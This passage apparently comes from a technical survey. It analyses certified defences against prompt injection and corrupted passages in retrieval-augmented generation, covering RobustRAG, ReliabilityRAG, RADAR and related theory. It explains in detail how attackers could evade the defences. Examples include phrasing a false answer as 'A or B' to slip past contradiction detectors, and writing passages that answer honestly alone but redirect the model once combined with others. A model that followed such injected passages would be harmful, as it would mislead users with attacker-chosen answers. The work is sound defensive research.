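| η | No guarantee | No-retrieval token only | Either token | Top token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 or less | Never | Never | Above 1 |
| 1 | Exact tie | Never | Above 0, up to 2 | Above 2 |
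| 4 | Exact tie | Above 0, up to 3 | Above 3, up to 5 | Above 5 |

At η = 0, the tree never forks, because the range in which either token can appear runs from k' to k' and is therefore empty. The system writes the top token whenever there is one, and the certificate requires A − B > k' at every step. This is the condition for majority voting under injection, with summed probabilities in place of vote counts.

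If the threshold η is at least k', the certificate cannot fail at any step with a positive lead. A lead of up to η − k' guarantees the no-retrieval token, and a lead between that and η + k' leaves two possible tokens, both known. The algorithm rejects an exact tie, even though a tie is safe because no token could then gain a lead of more than k'. With such a threshold, an attacker can never insert a token of their own and can only choose, at some steps, between the top token from the uncorrupted passages and the model's top token without retrieval.

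A larger η means that more of the text comes from the model's memory. With η = 4, the Everest example changes at the first step, where a lead of 4.7 now lets the attacker choose between "Nepal" and "the". If the model then writes "Himalayas" from memory, one of the finitely many possible texts is wrong because it lacks "Nepal", and τ falls to 0. A system with ten passages and η = 10 would ignore the passages entirely, because no token can lead by more than 10. It would be immune to every attack on them but would gain nothing from retrieval.

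Xiang and colleagues observed both effects with Mistral. Clean accuracy on RealtimeQA and Natural Questions fell as η rose. On Natural Questions, a higher η sometimes improved certified accuracy against larger budgets, but on RealtimeQA it did not. They attribute the difference to the model's memory, which is much more useful on Natural Questions than on recent news.

### Access to probabilities and repeatable output

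Secure decoding needs the model's probabilities, so it cannot use a service that returns only text. Even a service that returns probabilities may be impractical. Xiang and colleagues left GPT-3.5 out of these tests because each call returned probabilities for only one next token. With ten passages and the no-retrieval prompt, a 200-token biography could take 2,200 calls, and the service would process the whole prompt again each time. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can avoid this reprocessing by storing and reusing the intermediate results for the text so far.

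Like the proof for voting, this one requires repeatable output, which greedy decoding alone does not ensure. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B received one fixed prompt alone and in several batches (sets of prompts that the hardware processes together). In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output first differed from that of the prompt alone at token 58, while the other batches reproduced it exactly. Batching can therefore change the output, though one test cannot establish how often.

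*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces the problem to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and in fast software that order depends on the shape of the batch. These small differences can change which token is most probable when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. Greedy outputs differed between them, but calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones almost eliminated the variation in the probabilities.

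RobustRAG's isolation may therefore be imperfect in practice. If the system processes its ten prompts as one batch, a very long corrupted passage could change the shape of the batch, and with it the last digits of the uncorrupted passages' probabilities. These shifts matter only when a lead is very close to one of the limits, so a cautious evaluator could require every lead to clear its limit by a small margin. That margin does not protect the no-retrieval token, which the system picks by ordinary greedy decoding, so a near tie there could go either way. A higher η makes the answer depend on that token more often.

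### Certified results for short answers

For the two short-answer question sets, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0. Certified accuracy against one injected passage was 37% for Mistral and 31% for Llama-2 on RealtimeQA, and 29% for Mistral and 36% for Llama-2 on Natural Questions. Clean accuracy with the same method was between 53% and 62%, so many of the correct answers had no certificate.

At η = 0, the answer is certified only if the lead exceeds 1 at every token. The lead can be too small even when the passages agree on the facts. For example, it is close to zero if half of them favour "Mount" as the first word of the answer and half favour "Everest".

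The first version of the paper, which also used η = 0, gave 41% for Mistral and 24% for Llama-2 on RealtimeQA, and 34% and 27% on Natural Questions. Mistral's figures have since gone down and Llama-2's have gone up, by as much as nine points. Because of these shifts, the results do not show which model suits the method better.

Modifying one passage can reduce the lead by 2, as it can in a vote. Under such a modification, Mistral's certified accuracy fell by 14 points to 23% on RealtimeQA and by 16 points to 13% on Natural Questions. Keyword counting lost only 10 and 6 points, respectively, on the same questions.

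### Biographies and sampled estimates

Xiang and colleagues used higher thresholds for the 50 biographies, with η = 1 to favour quality when there is no attack and η = 4 to favour robustness. The scores are averages out of 100, and the attacker can inject at most one passage.

| Model | Clean score, η = 1 | Estimated worst score, η = 1 | Clean score, η = 4 | Certified score, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
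| Mistral | 71.2 | 45.6 | 63.4 | 51.2 |
| Llama-2 | 70.6 | 38.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

Without an attack, ordinary RAG scored 78.4 with Mistral and 71.8 with Llama-2. At η = 4, much of the text can come from the model's memory. This helps Mistral more than Llama-2, because Mistral scored 59.4 without any passages and Llama-2 scored 19.6.

The figures for η = 1 are estimates because the trees became too large. Each fork can double the number of possible texts, so ten forks can produce 1,024, and a biography has far more than ten tokens. At η = 1, the tree can fork at every positive lead up to 2. Such leads are probably common in free prose, where several words would often work equally well. At η = 4, the system usually responds to leads this small by writing the no-retrieval token, which does not create a fork.

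Some sets contained more than a thousand texts. Scoring them all with a language model would have been expensive, so Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100 and took the lowest score. As with testing a single attack, the result can be too high but never too low. If 1% of the texts in a set of a thousand were much worse than the rest, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about a third of the time. An attacker who knows the system would aim for those texts. The 45.6 and 38.8 are therefore not lower bounds, and the true values may be further below the certified scores for η = 4 than the table shows.

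### Certifying a judge's score

Even the guaranteed scores for η = 4 depend on a language model's judgment. For each person, GPT-4 wrote a reference biography from the Wikipedia article, and GPT-3.5 scored the system's text against it. Mistral's 51.2 is the average, over 50 people, of the lowest score that GPT-3.5 gave to any text in the tree. The proof establishes that the tree contains every text an attacker could cause, but not that GPT-3.5 scores those texts accurately, so a biography with a wrong date of birth might still receive 80 points.

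A score may also change when the judge scores the same text again. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three language models as judges three times each, with identical prompts and settings. When the judges had to pick the better of two conversations, the most consistent one, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Switching off random sampling makes the verdicts repeatable, but in their tests it slightly reduced agreement with human raters. They did not test GPT-3.5 as a judge, but its answers in the question tests also varied between runs.

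The certified figure is the lowest of several hundred noisy scores, so it is probably low partly by chance. It tends to fall below the average score that the worst text would receive over many readings, and in that respect it is pessimistic. A single new reading could still give a lower score.

A judge can score consistently and still be inaccurate. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight models score 300 short texts from 0 to 100, the scale used for the biographies. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, repeated its score exactly on 97.3% of the texts, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine human raters and were 23 points too high on average. The study was small and used texts by a very weak model, so the numbers may not apply to GPT-3.5 and biographies. But an error that large would make it hard to tell how useful a guaranteed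 score of 51.2 is to a reader.

Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model is an imperfect judge, but say they used one because it was the most effective automatic option. Human readers could replace it, but they would be slow because they would have to score every text in every tree to find the lowest score.

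## Selecting passages that do not contradict each other

RobustRAG never combines the passages in one prompt, and its biographies scored lower than those of ordinary RAG when there was no attack. ReliabilityRAG, which Shen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also starts by running the model on each passage separately, but it uses those answers only to decide which passages to keep. It then puts the full text of the selected passages into a single prompt. If the filter has removed every corrupted passage, the model reads only uncorrupted text and can write as freely as an undefended system.

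### From isolated answers to a graph

The filter uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small language model trained to estimate how likely one statement is to imply another, contradict it, or do neither. The whole procedure has six steps.

1. The main model answers the question once for each passage, and the system drops every passage that yields "I don't know".
2. The NLI model compares every pair of remaining answers. Ten answers make 45 pairs.
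3. The system builds a graph with one point for each passage. It draws an edge between two points if the NLI model gives a contradiction a probability of at least 0.5.
4. It finds the largest set of passages with no edge between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set.
5. If several sets tie for the largest, it uses the search ranking to choose one.
6. The main model answers the question from the passages in the chosen set.

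The fourth step searches every subset of the passages, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional passage. Twenty passages have about a million subsets, which an ordinary processor can check in milliseconds. For much longer lists, Shen and colleagues designed a version that samples passages. Replacing the cut-off of 0.5 with values between 0.2 and 0.8 changed the results little, because the NLI model's probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1.

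### Five passages, two of them corrupted

Shen and colleagues illustrate the method with the question of which smartphone sold best in the United States in 2023. Five passages, in ranked order, produce these isolated answers:

iPhone 14, iPhone 14, iPhone, fakePhone, fakePhone

An attacker wrote the last two. A vote that counted exact wording would tie, with two votes each for "iPhone 14" and "fakePhone" and one for "iPhone". An NLI model can detect that "iPhone" and "iPhone 14" are compatible, so it removes much of the difficulty that differences in wording cause when a question offers no answer options.

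A perfect detector would draw six edges, one between each iPhone passage and each fakePhone passage. The largest set without edges would then be {1, 2, 3}. In Shen and colleagues' graph, however, the detector has missed the contradictions between passage 5 and passages 1 and 2, so {1, 2, 5} also has no edges and is as large as {1, 2, 3}. The two sets cannot be combined because there is an edge between passages 3 and 5.

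To break the tie, the system compares the two sets member by member, starting with the highest rank. Both begin with passages 1 and 2, and passage 3 ranks above passage 5, so the system keeps {1, 2, 3}. If passages 3 and 5 had swapped ranks, the same rule would have kept a corrupted passage.

### The guarantee with a perfect detector

Suppose that the honest passages all agree, that each of them contradicts every corrupted passage, and that the contradiction detector makes no mistakes. ReliabilityRAG then keeps all the honest passages and no corrupted ones whenever fewer than half of the k retrieved passages are corrupted (k' < k/2).

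- No edge connects two honest passages, so together they form a set without edges. It has k − k' members, which is more than k/2.
- Every corrupted passage has an edge to every honest one, so a set without edges that contains a corrupted passage cannot contain an honest one. It has at most k' members, which is fewer than k/2.

The honest passages therefore form the single largest consistent set, even if the corrupted passages all support the same false answer. With ten passages, the filter removes up to four corrupted ones. If five of the ten are corrupted, the two sets tie and the filter uses the ranking to choose between them.

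Selecting passages this way is close to majority voting. If the answers fall into groups that agree internally and contradict each other, the largest set without edges is the largest group. When every honest passage votes for the same answer, the voting condition A − B > k' becomes k − k' > k', which is the requirement here.

However, voting needs no assumption about what the corrupted passages say, since each can add only one vote. In the graph, a passage that contradicts nothing belongs to every largest set without edges, because adding it to any such set creates no edges. An attacker's passage is therefore certain to be selected if the detector finds no contradiction between its answer and any other.

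### The guarantee with an imperfect detector

Shen and colleagues also prove a theorem for a detector that makes mistakes. Let ε₁ be the highest probability that it reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ the highest probability that it misses one between an honest answer and a corrupted one. Let m = k − k' be the number of honest passages. The theorem requires k' to be at most k/5, and it requires

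ε₁ < μ/m and ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em),

where e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and 1/2, and δ is a constant between 0 and 1. For large enough k, the probability that the chosen set contains a corrupted passage then falls exponentially as k grows.

The constant μ is the share of honest passages that can be lost to false contradictions without invalidating the proof. A larger μ allows more false contradictions but fewer missed ones. With ten passages, two of them corrupted, and μ = 1/4, the rate of false contradictions must be below 1/32, or about 3%. The rate of missed contradictions must be below 23% if δ is close to 0, and below about 11% if δ is close to 1.

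The proof uses a target size of (1 − μ)m, which is six of the eight honest passages in this example. A corrupted passage can enter the chosen set only if at least one of two bad events occurs.

The first bad event occurs when false contradictions put at least one edge within every set of six honest passages. This requires at least three false edges among the eight honest passages, because with two or fewer, removing one passage per edge leaves at least six with no edges between them. Eight passages form 28 pairs, so if ε₁ is 1/32 and errors are independent, the probability of three or more false edges is about 6%.

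In the second, a set of six that includes a corrupted passage has no edges. If the set has one corrupted passage and five uncorrupted ones, the detector must have missed all five contradictions between them. There are two corrupted passages and 56 ways to choose five uncorrupted ones from eight, so the probability of this is at most 2 × 56 × ε₂⁵, or 3.6% if ε₂ is 20%. Sets with both corrupted passages require eight misses and add about 0.02%.

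If neither event occurs, every largest set contains only honest passages, so for these error rates the selection is clean with probability at least 90%. The theorem's general formulas give much weaker results for ten passages because they use looser estimates that are useful only when k is large. For the first bad event, the formula exp(−μ(m − 1)/6) gives 75%, while the direct calculation gives 6%. One step in bounding the probability of the second event requires k to be about 15 or more when μ = 1/4.

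The next table shows how the conditions change with k, when a fifth of the passages are corrupted and μ = 1/4.

| Passages k | Honest passages m | Limit on ε₁ | Limit on ε₂ (δ near 0) | Formula for the first bad event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 3.1% | 23% | 75% |
| 20 | 16 | 1.6% | 25% | 54% |
| 50 | 40 | 0.6% | 27% | 20% |
| 100 | 80 | 0.3% | 27% | 4% |

The bound improves with more passages, but the limit on false contradictions also becomes stricter. A detector that wrongly reports a contradiction for 1% of honest pairs satisfies the condition for at most 24 honest passages at μ = 1/4, and for fewer than 50 at any permitted μ. Because a fixed detector does not become more accurate as the list grows, it cannot sustain the exponential improvement.

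### Simulations with ten and twenty passages

Because the theorem concerns large k, Shen and colleagues simulated smaller graphs. They drew false edges between honest passages with 5% probability, and left out edges between honest and corrupted passages with 20% or 40% probability. Corrupted passages never contradicted each other. For each setting, they generated 5,000 random graphs and counted how often any of the largest sets contained a corrupted passage. This count is slightly pessimistic, since the ranking might have settled a tie in favour of an honest set.

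They report that this proportion stayed near zero with up to about three corrupted passages out of ten, or about seven out of twenty. Both shares are well above the one-fifth that the theorem allows. The simulated error rates are also too high for the theorem, because no permitted μ is compatible with both 5% false contradictions and 20% missed ones. The simulations therefore suggest that the method works under worse conditions than the proof covers, but they do not prove it.

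Their two thresholds also do not distinguish between the two rates of missed contradictions, even though a corrupted passage has a 0.006% chance of avoiding contradiction with six particular honest passages at the lower rate and a 0.4% chance at the higher one. The simulations use random edges instead of text, so they cannot show what error rates a real detector would have against a real attacker.

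### How accurate the detector is

Shen and colleagues use a version of DeBERTa-v3, a publicly available language model, as the detector. They cite an accuracy of about 91% on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs, and 70% on ANLI, a deliberately difficult collection. The error rate of about 9% on MNLI includes every kind of misclassification, so it cannot be compared directly with the 3% limit on false contradictions.

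The benchmarks have three categories, so a detector that confuses "implies" with "neither" loses a point even though the graph would be the same. The benchmarks also contain a different mix of pairs. For ε₁, only pairs of honest answers to the same question matter, and many of these are nearly identical, so they are probably easier than the pairs in MNLI. For ε₂, the relevant pairs include an answer that an attacker has influenced, and these may be harder than anything in ANLI. Shen and colleagues do not measure either rate on isolated answers, so it is unknown whether the detector meets the theorem's conditions.

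They did test the system with a worse detector, by reversing each verdict at random with a fixed probability. Under injected commands, Mistral-7B answered 65% to 67% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly with 10% of verdicts reversed, depending on where the corrupted passage ranked, and 51% to 55% with 50% reversed. At 50%, the edges contain no information about which passages contradict each other, yet ordinary RAG scored only 12% when the corrupted passage ranked last. Some of the measured robustness must therefore come from something other than detecting contradictions. One likely source is that a random graph has many edges, so the system discards many passages, often including the corrupted one. Good accuracy under attack is thus weak evidence that the detector is reliable.

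### Errors that the attacker can choose

The proof assumes that the detector's errors are independent. This is why ε₂ appears to the fifth power in the example, where the detector has to miss five contradictions. But the five honest answers may be nearly identical, so if the detector misses the contradiction between a wording of the false answer and one "Everest", it will probably miss the other four as well. With ε₂ at 20%, the probability of five misses is 0.03% if errors are independent and 20% if they always occur together.

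Attackers can also try out wordings until one works against the answers they expect, because the detector is public and deterministic. RobustRAG's certificate allows for an attacker who knows the whole system, and against such an attacker ε₂ could be close to 1 for a carefully chosen text.

Correlated detector errors do less harm among the honest passages. If the detector wrongly flags one oddly phrased answer as contradicting all seven others, it creates seven false edges, but the system can remove them all by dropping that passage.

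Shen and colleagues defend the assumption about ε₂ by arguing that an attacker gains nothing unless the answer changes. However, a corrupted passage can change the answer without contradicting the honest ones. If the honest passages yield "Everest" and the corrupted one yields "Everest, best climbed with Summit Tours", the two are compatible, and the advertisement gets through. The defence is more convincing for questions with one short answer, where a false answer contradicts the true one.

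They also built an attack on this weak point. If the true answer is A and the attacker wants B, the injected command tells the model to output "A or B", which the detector rarely treats as contradicting A. They tested the attack on the sampling version of their system with 50 passages. When the corrupted passage was ranked first, it entered the final selection for 72% of the questions, compared with 61% for a command to output B alone. Accuracy did not fall, because a model that reads "A or B" alongside several honest passages supporting A usually answers A. The test does not rule out other passages that are both hard to detect and harmful.

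### Honest passages that are irrelevant or disagree

In both theorems, k counts only relevant passages, because the system drops those that yield "I don't know". Shen and colleagues found that, on average, 26% of passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA contained the correct answer word for word. Passages can also express an answer in other words, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

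At these rates, a list of ten has perhaps three relevant honest passages. One corrupted passage would then make up a quarter of the relevant ones, more than the fifth that the theorem for imperfect detectors allows. The result for a perfect detector would still cover this case, because it needs only an honest majority. For their experiments with several corrupted passages, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant passages with rephrased copies of relevant ones, which brings the data closer to what the theorems assume.

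Relevant honest passages may also disagree. *Contradictions in Context* (2025), a study of RAG in healthcare, found more than 5,400 pairs of documents with high contradiction scores, including some pairs with similar meanings. It compared individual sentences, so many of these pairs might still give compatible answers to a particular question. But disagreement makes the attacker's task easier. If four honest passages support one answer and three support another, two corrupted passages can give the second answer a majority of five to four.

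Some questions have no single answer that honest sources could agree on. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a future system could detect when there are several large sets of compatible passages, then either present each view or ask the user to clarify the question.

### Search rank as evidence

The ranking affects ReliabilityRAG's main algorithm only when there is a tie, which is likely when few passages are relevant. If one honest passage gives the answer as Everest and one corrupted passage gives it as Fuji, the texts alone don't show which is correct, so the algorithm keeps the higher-ranked passage. The attack therefore succeeds only if the corrupted passage ranks above the honest one, so being able to corrupt only the bottom of the list isn't enough.

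In *RADAR*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) independently tested ReliabilityRAG and found that its accuracy varied with the position of the corrupted passage. With ten RealtimeQA passages and a DeepSeek model, accuracy under an injected command was 74% when the corrupted passage was last and 69% when it was first. Part of this gap may arise because corrupting the first passage can also remove the most useful text.

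The tie-breaking rule gives the top passage a lot of influence. The rule compares the highest-ranked members first, so {1, 9, 10} beats {2, 3, 4}, although the second set looks better overall. If the top passage is corrupted, a set containing it therefore still wins every tie against a set without it. Shen and colleagues describe the rule as one of many possible choices.

The argument for trusting the ranking rests on search engines' experience with manipulated pages, but the experiments did not use Google's order. Google's snippets often break off before the important information, so a separate model reordered them by how well each fits the question. Whoever writes a text controls this fit, unlike a site's reputation. The experiments also placed the corrupted passage at a chosen rank, so they do not test how hard it would be for an attacker to reach that rank.

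Other collections would need a different signal. Shen and colleagues suggest citation counts for academic papers, and the author's seniority or the date of the last update for company documents.

RADAR, which Chen and colleagues propose as an improvement, uses rank even when there is no tie. It assigns each passage a penalty for being dropped, which is higher if the passage ranks well and its answer agrees with the others, and a penalty for being kept, which is higher if its answer contradicts well-supported ones. It also adds a penalty for separating two passages whose answers agree. A minimum cut algorithm then finds the division into kept and dropped passages with the lowest total penalty, without checking every subset. Chen and colleagues prove that the division minimizes this total, but this does not establish that it separates honest passages from corrupted ones.

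### What reaches the final prompt

ReliabilityRAG checks the short answer the model gives from each passage alone, but then puts the full text of the selected passages in the final prompt. Its proofs assume that a passage affects the model the same way whether it is read alone or with others. An attacker could write a passage that tells the model to answer "Everest" if it is the only document and "Fuji" otherwise. Read alone, the passage would produce the same answer as the honest passages, so even a perfect contradiction detector would keep it, and the instruction to answer "Fuji" would then take effect in the final prompt.

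Shen and colleagues list this attack as a limitation of their work. They consider it less practical because the passage must eventually cause a false output, which requires content that diverges from the honest sources. But that divergence may not appear until the final prompt, after the detector has finished, so the problem remains.

One remedy is to give the final model only the isolated answers, as RADAR does in its version for questions that it answers repeatedly as the evidence changes. This keeps the passages' text out of the final prompt, but an attacker can still influence the isolated answer from a corrupted passage, and the model loses the detail that made whole passages worth keeping.

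Long answers cause a further difficulty because developers usually train NLI models on pairs of sentences, while two biographies may each contain dozens of claims and contradict each other on only one. Shen and colleagues expect their detector to work less well on such texts. *MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng et al., 2026) instead draws the graph between individual claims from different documents. If the system finds no consistent set of claims supported by several sources, it can ignore the retrieved passages and answer from the model's memory.

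Selecting only honest passages does not ensure a correct answer, and Shen and colleagues report no certified accuracy to compare with RobustRAG's. An evaluator could calculate one under the assumptions of the perfect-detector theorem, where the system keeps exactly the relevant honest passages that the attacker left in place. With ten passages and an attack budget of two, 56 different sets could remain, each missing at most two of the original passages. The evaluator could run the model on each set and count the question as certified if all 56 answers were correct.

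## Voting over randomly sampled subsets

ReliabilityRAG's exact search is fast for twenty passages but infeasible for fifty, which have about 10¹⁵ subsets. The search also evaluates each passage by the answer it produces alone, so a passage that supplies half of an answer looks irrelevant. Suppose the question is whether Everest is higher than K2, and half the passages give Everest's height while the other half give K2's. No single passage answers the question, but a random pair contains both heights about half the time.

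Shen and colleagues therefore designed a second algorithm, which reads small random subsets and compares their answers.

1. The system gives every passage a reliability weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. It draws s passages at random. Each draw picks a passage with a probability equal to its weight and then puts it back, so a subset can contain the same passage twice.
3. The model answers the question from this subset.
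4. The system repeats the second and third steps for T rounds.
5. An aggregator combines the T answers into one.

The weights can come from the retriever's scores or from the ranking alone. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues retrieved 50 passages and made each weight 10% smaller than the one above it (passage i's weight was proportional to 0.9^(i−1)). They drew 20 pairs per question (s = 2, T = 20). With these weights, 40 draws contain about 19 different passages on average, mostly from the top of the list, so more than half of the 50 usually go unread.

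The aggregator can be any rule, including a majority vote. Shen and colleagues used their contradiction graph, with one point per subset instead of one per passage, and put the passages from the selected subsets into the final prompt. The graph search time then depends on the number of rounds, not on the number of retrieved passages.

### Forerunners in privacy, training data and images

This design is called sample and aggregate, a name that comes from privacy research. *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2011) describes a way to publish statistics about a database without revealing anything about any one person in it. The method computes a statistic on many small random samples, combines the results with a rule that ignores outliers, and adds random noise. Each person's record appears in few of the samples, so changing it hardly affects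 the combined result. The paper shows that with m samples, each containing 1/m of the database, with high probability no record appears in more than √m of them. Because the combined result barely depends on any one record, it is also hard for one corrupted record to distort.

Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied sampling to corrupted training data. Bagging is an old technique that trains many classifiers, each on a random subsample of the training set drawn with replacement, and lets them vote. If an attacker alters a share ρ of the training examples and each subsample contains s of them, a share (1 − ρ)^s of all possible subsamples is unaffected. Each of the others can take a vote from the leading class and give it to a rival. The prediction therefore stays the same if the winner's lead, as a share of all possible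 votes, is more than

2 × (1 − (1 − ρ)^s),

apart from a small rounding term. This is the condition A − B > 2k' for modified passages, written in shares instead of votes. Jia and colleagues prove that nobody can improve on it without assuming something about how the classifiers learn.

The researchers could not train a classifier on every possible subsample, so they trained 1,000 and estimated the winning label's lead from those, allowing for sampling error. On the MNIST digits, they certified 91.1% of the test images against 100 altered training examples out of 60,000. Each subsample had 100 examples, so 85% of subsamples contain no altered example. Certification is much harder in retrieval, because one corrupted passage among 50 is 2% of the list, while 100 altered examples were 0.17% of the training set.

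In randomized smoothing, the random element is noise added to an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to every pixel many times and return the class that the classifier chooses most often. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up p_B, no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

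can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The proof treats the classifier as a black box, so it works for very large networks, as sampling passages works for any language model. Cohen and colleagues also had to estimate the probabilities from random trials, and they paid for protection with accuracy. The version that certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5 had an ordinary accuracy of 67%, and the one they chose for a radius of 3 certified 12% and had an ordinary accuracy of 44%.

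### The chance that enough subsets are clean

In ReliabilityRAG, let ρ be the total weight of the corrupted passages. Each draw picks an honest passage with probability 1 − ρ, and the draws are independent, so a subset of s passages is clean with probability

p = (1 − ρ)^s.

Over T rounds, the expected number of clean subsets is Tp, but an unlucky run can produce fewer. Suppose that the aggregator works as long as no more than a share α of the subsets is corrupted. It then needs at least (1 − α)T clean ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the average of T independent yes-or-no outcomes falls short of its expected value. The chance of a shortfall of t or more is at most exp(−2Tt²). Here the shortfall that causes failure is p − (1 − α), so

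chance of too few clean subsets ≤ exp(−2T(p − (1 − α))²).

The bound requires p to be greater than 1 − α. The chance of failure then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

Unlike in the theorem about the contradiction detector, independence is a safe assumption here because the system draws the subsets itself and the content of the passages doesn't affect the draw.

Shen and colleagues work through an example with ρ = 0.1, s = 2, T = 20 and α = 1/2. A pair is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and the chance that fewer than ten of the 20 pairs are clean is at most

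exp(−2 × 20 × (0.81 − 0.5)²) = 2.1%.

They conclude that the system gives a robust answer with a probability of at least 97.9%. Hoeffding's inequality is loose for such small numbers. The exact binomial probability of fewer than ten clean pairs is 0.035%, or 0.17% if a ten-to-ten split also counts as a failure. The second figure is safer because the theorem assumes an aggregator that works when fewer than half of the subsets are corrupted, although the proof treats an even split as a success. Both figures are below the 2.1% bound on the probability of failure.

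### What the 97.9% assumes

The theorem multiplies the probability that enough subsets are clean by the probability that the aggregator then succeeds. The 97.9% figure comes from setting the second probability to 100%, which assumes that the aggregator never fails when at least half of the subsets are clean.

With a perfect detector, the contradiction graph nearly meets this standard, provided that all clean subsets yield compatible answers and each of these answers contradicts every answer from a corrupted subset. The theorem for an imperfect detector allows only a fifth of the points to be corrupted. With α = 1/5, at least 80% of the subsets must be clean, and the expected share is 81%, which leaves a margin of one percentage point. With that margin, the bound requires about 19,000 rounds to reach the same 2.1%. An exact calculation lowers this to roughly 6,300, which is still far too many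 for the model calls on one question and for the graph search. With only 20 rounds, the probability that at most four subsets are corrupted is 67%.

The requirement depends heavily on ρ. If the corrupted passages had 5% of the weight instead of 10%, about 180 rounds would be enough.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, a corrupted top passage reached the final selection for 61% of the RealtimeQA questions, so the selection was robust, in the paper's sense, for 39% of them rather than 97.9%. The settings were almost exactly those of the worked example, with 20 pairs and 10.05% of the weight on the corrupted passage. The mathematics of the draw is sound, so the failures must come from the aggregator.

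There are at least two likely reasons. First, a pair with one honest and one corrupted passage can still yield the honest answer. The detector then finds no contradiction, so the corrupted passage enters the final prompt along with the honest one. The assumption that corrupted material always contradicts honest material is therefore harder to defend for subsets than for single passages.

Second, many clean subsets do not contain the answer. If the 26% of RealtimeQA passages that contain the correct answer word for word were spread evenly through the list, a clean pair would include at least one of them 45% of the time. With the top passage corrupted, 20 rounds would produce about sixteen clean pairs, only seven of them useful, and four corrupted ones. Once the system drops subsets that yield "I don't know", only the useful clean pairs are left to outvote the corrupted ones, which would match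 or outnumber them about 18% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because useful passages probably cluster near the top and some clean passages express the answer in other words. Shen and colleagues also observe that filtering out irrelevant material increases the attacker's share of the weight.

In their abstract, Shen and colleagues claim only "some robustness guarantees" for the sampling version, which is a fair description.

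### How rank changes the corruption budget

The guarantee for majority voting depends on how many passages are corrupted. With weighted sampling, it depends on the total weight of the corrupted passages, so it can hold or fail for the same number of them. The next table compares the decaying weights used in the experiments with equal weights, for 50 passages read in pairs.

| Corrupted passages | Their weight, decaying | Clean pairs, decaying | Their weight, equal | Clean pairs, equal |
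|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 10% | 81% | 2% | 96% |
| Top five | 41% | 35% | 10% | 81% |
| Bottom five | 0.4% | 99% | 10% | 81% |
| Bottom twenty | 4% | 93% | 40% | 36% |

Decaying weights help if attackers can reach only the lower ranks but hurt if they can reach the top. With decaying weights, an attacker who controls the top four of the 50 passages leaves only 43% of pairs clean, so no majority rule can be expected to work. With equal weights, an attacker would have to corrupt 15 passages to push the share of clean pairs below half. Decaying weights therefore rely on the search engine to keep corrupted passages out of the top ranks, and equal weights may be the better choice for a company's internal index.

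The table also helps interpret a test in which Shen and colleagues corrupted up to 20 of the 50 passages, always starting from the bottom. Their method's accuracy on Natural Questions declined slowly, while that of RobustRAG's keyword version collapsed much faster. The bottom 20 passages make up 40% of the list but carry less than 4% of the weight. RobustRAG weights all passages equally, so it faced an attack about ten times as large. Corrupting the top 20 passages instead would have left only about 1% of pairs clean.

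### Measured accuracy by rank

Shen and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA with the same injected command at different ranks in a list of 50 passages. Accuracy was about 48% with the command at rank 1 and about 67% at rank 50. Two other runs with the same settings gave higher accuracy at both ranks, with gaps of 17 and 18 points. When the questions came with answer options, accuracy was 70% at rank 1 and 79% at rank 50, a gap of only 9 points. The next table combines the accuracies from their main comparison with the chance of drawing the passage that contains the command, calculated from its weight.

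| | Rank 1 | Rank 25 | Rank 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the corrupted passage | 10% | 0.8% | 0.06% |
| Chance that 20 pairs include it | 99% | 27% | 2% |
| Questions on which it is finally selected | 61% | 12% | 0.8% |
| Accuracy, ReliabilityRAG with sampling | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| Accuracy, RobustRAG with keywords | 48% | 51% | 51% |
| Accuracy, ordinary RAG | 41% | 20% | 9% |

Without an attack, the sampling version scored 72%, RobustRAG 51% and ordinary RAG 67%. When the corrupted passage was at rank 50, the sampling version's score did not drop, mainly because the system almost never sampled that passage. Ordinary RAG showed the opposite pattern, which Shen and colleagues attribute to Mistral's tendency to give more weight to text near the end of its prompt.

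When half of the detector's verdicts were reversed at random, accuracy was still 66% with the corrupted passage at rank 25 and 65% at rank 50, but it fell to 42% at rank 1. The detector therefore matters most when the corrupted passage is near the top. Lower down, the weights provide most of the protection.

The attacker's chosen answer appeared in about 22% of responses when the command was at rank 1 and 1% when it was at rank 50. RobustRAG had a lower rate at rank 1. The sampling version had a more serious weakness on the biographies. With the top passage corrupted, it scored 57.5 out of 100 with Mistral, below RobustRAG at 59.4 and ordinary RAG at 67.9. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored slightly higher than ordinary RAG, 75.6 against 75.3.

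Flatter weights reduce the gap in accuracy between attacks at different ranks. Shen and colleagues tried weights that decrease linearly with rank, which give the top passage about 4% of the total weight. Accuracy rose slightly for an attack at rank 1 and fell slightly for attacks at ranks 25 and 50.

### How many passages to read together

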